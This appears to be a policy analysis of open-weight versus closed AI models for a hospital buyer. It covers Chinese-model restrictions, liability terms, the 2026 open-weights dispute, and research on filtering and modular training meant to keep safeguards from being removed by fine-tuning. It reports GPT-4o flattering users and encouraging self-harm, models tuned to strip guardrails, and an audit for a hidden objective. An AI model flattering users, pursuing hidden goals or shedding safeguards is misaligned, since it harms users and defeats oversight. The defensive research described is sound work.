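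The chairs compare the trend to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that models are worse in one respect, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. The hospital could therefore unknowingly buy a closed product that contains a Chinese open-weight model. The chairs also warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how these models behave.

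The comparison with Huawei has limits. The committees accept that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Also, most of the work of replacing a model is testing. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but a hospital that had already tested a second model could switch in a day.

The report's 12 recommendations have no legal force. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models and components inside a product. The US government counts health care as critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether flagging radiology reports would count as a sensitive function, but a hospital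 run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, or a company that sells to one, should plan for a ban.

In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered all federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their IT systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A month earlier, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)). That dispute could lead to further restrictions on buyers who had no part in it.

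China could cut off supply as well. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering export limits on AI technology, including open weights. The House chairs add that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A hospital would keep the file it had downloaded, under its original licence, but might not get the next version.

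Any regulated buyer can prepare cheaply for a ban on Chinese models by recording the base model behind every system it runs, contractually requiring suppliers to do the same, and keeping a tested replacement from another country. Choosing Ergo or another American model would avoid such a ban but would not reveal any more about the training data.

### What a closed provider promises

A hospital that uses a closed model gets a contract and a provider it can call for support. The provider watches for attacks and repairs faults for all its customers at once, although each repair may also change the system the hospital tested. A hospital that runs open weights has to learn of a fault itself, then find a workaround, fine-tune the model or wait for the developer's next release. It can pay a specialist company for support, but that company usually cannot retrain the original model either.

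Providers also show customers certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, for which outside auditors check how a company protects data and controls access to its systems. A newer standard, ISO 42001, covers how a company manages AI projects. These certificates are good reasons to trust a provider with patient text, but the auditors do not test whether the model can find a brain haemorrhage.

Buyers are most likely to overestimate a contract's protection when it comes to liability. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms have generally limited each side's liability to about what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For the hospital that is $6,000, while a patient harmed by a missed haemorrhage might claim millions. Common open licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, provide the model "as is", with no warranty or liability. This $6,000 difference should not decide which model the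 hospital chooses. A large hospital group might negotiate a higher limit, and its insurer should see the terms before anyone signs.

A finished medical device would offer more, because its manufacturer has to report serious injuries to the FDA and correct defects, whichever model the device uses. But the hospital would have to wait for one that uses generative AI.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will shift some of the risk. For products sold from 9 December 2026, it treats software as a product and prevents companies from using contracts to escape liability to an injured person. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product is responsible for the resulting product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product may also count as its manufacturer, so a European hospital should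 ask a lawyer about this before fine-tuning a model.

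## The dispute over publishing the most capable weights

A hospital that has downloaded a model's weights can rely on its copy because nobody else can change it or take it away. Everyone else who downloads the weights has the same protection, including people who want to break into computer systems or make a pathogen. The developer cannot see what they do with the model, block their requests or recall their copies.

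Two of OpenAI's 2025 releases illustrate the difference. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that outside testers found that an April update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, whose downloads from Hugging Face eventually exceeded 3 million a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have stopped offering the weights, but existing copies would have kept working.

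A provider's power to withdraw a model can also hurt customers who have done nothing wrong, as it did when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June 2026.

### The letter and the reply

The dispute became urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. The Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026).

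On 24 July, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had 235 signatories by early August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They say open weights let many researchers look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. They concede that developers lose control of weights after publishing them, but oppose a ban because they believe defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

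Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He also opposes a ban, and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals, because few of them operate as legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful model, which it could do in secret without publishing anything.

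Amodei thinks open weights can make misuse more likely, because developers can hardly monitor them and cannot withdraw them. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He accepts that open weights give customers more control, but he disputes that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

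Neither side wants a ban, and in practice they disagree about timing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. If a harm appears only after a developer has published a model's weights, a new rule can restrict later models but cannot recall the published weights.

The Open Source Initiative has a different complaint. In September, it argued that people who want to know why a model gave an answer, or whether to trust it, need the training code and information about the data as well as the weights. This weakens the letter's case for scrutiny, since most open-weight developers publish neither the code nor that information. But Özcan and colleagues warn that publishing everything also gives attackers more to work with.

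### Who stands to gain

Nearly every company in the dispute has money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, so it gains whenever someone publishes a good one. Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese models put welcome pressure on prices. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and both were preparing to go public, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out.

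Closed developers could benefit from rules that burden their open competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called this a risk of regulatory capture. The article, published two days before the letter, also described OpenAI as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, but OpenAI then signed the letter. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have feared that the government would decide which models companies can offer.

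These interests are a good reason to look at the evidence on the points where the two sides disagree, but they do not make anyone's argument wrong. Amodei, for instance, opposes a ban that would protect his company from cheap competition.

### Do fixes reach the copies?

Scrutiny of open-source software works because people who find a flaw can report it and users can install the fix. Open weights help people find flaws. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier. In Anthropic's auditing game, the only team that failed to find the hidden objective was the one limited to an API.

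Repairs to open-weight models are harder to distribute. A developer can publish a corrected model, but each user must decide to switch, and someone misusing the old one will not. A careful hospital may also delay because it needs to test the corrected model first. Casper and colleagues find that researchers have no reliable way to track where open-weight models spread or how people use them, so nobody can say how many people keep the faulty version.

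Casper and colleagues also report that people have tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. In a pilot of a counter-terrorism benchmark, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails left on models modified in this way, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism research journal.

The evidence therefore supports the signatories' view on finding faults and Amodei's view on correcting them. Scrutiny of an open model probably helps its successors, and closed models that share the weakness, more than the model itself. Outsiders can also get a closed model corrected, as happened with GPT-4o, but its fault was visible in ordinary conversation.

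### Can safeguards survive modification?

A closed provider can screen requests with a separate filter. People who run an open-weight model can leave the filter out, so any lasting safeguard has to be in the weights. Most developers add safeguards late in training, when the model already has the dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo the methods available in 2025.

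O'Brien's team tried to keep knowledge of biological threats out of models from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after a program had searched the text for terms linked to such threats. In the strictest version, they removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In another version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

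They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. After 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, the models still did poorly on a public test of related but harmless knowledge. That was over ten times as much training as models with the earlier safeguards could withstand. The filtered models' general abilities did not suffer. Training on unrelated text weakened the earlier safeguards but not the protection from filtering, which would matter to a hospital that fine-tunes a model without meaning to teach it biology.

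A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in a prompt, and no defence in the study withstood a combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many, because someone who can run 100 can usually run more. They think good training data would be harder to get. The harmless dataset and test they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering seems to work for precise technical knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Even for knowledge, the results vary. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They consider it an open question whether filtering can remove hacking skills without removing the skills defenders need.

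Filtering also produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities. A newer method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), puts each sensitive subject in a part of the model that the developer can remove. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added four small modules to each layer, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. In simplified form, the layer's output is:

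h_out = C(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h)

C is the shared part, E₁ to E₄ are the modules, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only half the time, so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. One training run gives 16 combinations of modules, and a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights.

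Removing a module worked about as well as filtering at every size tested, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. It worked better than filtering when half the training text had no subject labels, as might happen with text from the web. The team scored each model by how far through normal training a standard model would be when it predicted text equally well. On the removed subjects, where a lower score is better, filtered models scored 0.85 and GRAM scored 0.60. A score of zero is unrealistic because general language skill helps a model predict any text.

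This evidence is promising but early. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the removed knowledge with only about half a million tokens, while O'Brien's team used 600 times as many. Their largest model was hundreds of times smaller than the largest open-weight models, and they do not know how the training that turns a model into an assistant would affect the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so.

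If such methods work on large models, they would remove much of the conflict for buyers with narrow needs. A model can flag a brain haemorrhage without being trained on text about making viruses more dangerous. The hospital should still test a filtered model on reports about infections, because a crude word list could also remove useful medical text.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The signatories' best recent example is Hugging Face, whose responders turned to an open-weight model when closed models' guardrails blocked their investigation. The case shows that defenders sometimes need open weights, but not that they benefit from them more than attackers do.

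NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that British and American government testers ran days before the model's weights were due to be released. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, compared with 24% for the open-weight GLM-5.2. On the hardest part, it did not take full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models averaged 20, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. By the calculation used for the hospital's test, no successes in 41 tasks is still consistent with a success rate of up to 7% on similar tasks.

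Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at attacking software. But the closed models were tested with their providers' filters switched off, and the public versions have those filters on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the attacks. An attacker might therefore get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses.

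Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, which gives defenders some time. If developers of closed models let defenders use a new model first, they can look for vulnerabilities before an open model can exploit them. Defenders also have to install the fixes in time, and a hospital that needs a year to update its scanners' software would still be exposed.

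Biology may favour attackers more. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Better models might speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to run trials and build factories. The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs between fields, so a developer could reasonably publish a model with strong programming skills after removing its knowledge of dangerous viruses.

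### Release according to tested risk

Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers based on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank shares health data. Others could use it in a controlled environment without getting the weights. Some models might never be safe enough for any open tier.

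Each developer currently sets its own threshold. In 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek meanwhile published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure the danger Anthropic warned about, so R1 may have been safer, but there was no common test to determine whether it was.

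In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a testing body that the industry would fund and the US government would oversee, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Its reviews would be voluntary at first. Amodei thinks testing must be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement. The House chairs' later report instead recommends restrictions based on a model's country of origin.

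Casper and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a developer offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. A trial period adds little safety if the developer has already promised to publish the weights by a set date, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.

Neither the signatories nor Amodei have specified a result that would change their minds. The following results ought to:

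| Question | Should move supporters of release towards caution | Should move sceptics towards release |
|---|---|---|
| Do fixes reach the copies? | Months after a correction, most hosts and users still run the faulty version | Most switch within weeks, and misuse of old copies stays rare |
| Do safeguards survive? | Independent testers cheaply restore a dangerous ability in a large filtered model | Restoring it costs about as much as teaching it to a model that never had it |
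| Do defenders gain more? | With the same model, attackers find and use flaws faster than defenders can repair them | Defenders find the flaws and install repairs first, even on old equipment |

The testers should not work for the developer or its competitors, and they should set the thresholds before they see any results. Otherwise, each side could explain away a result it disliked.

Tiered release would affect few hospitals in the near term, because a model with 27 billion weights may be enough for sorting reports and is unlikely to reach the top risk tier. A hospital that needed a restricted model might qualify for a vetted download and could then run every white-box check on its own machines. It would have to meet the developer's security standards and might also have to agree to delete the weights on request. In that case, it would again need a tested replacement.
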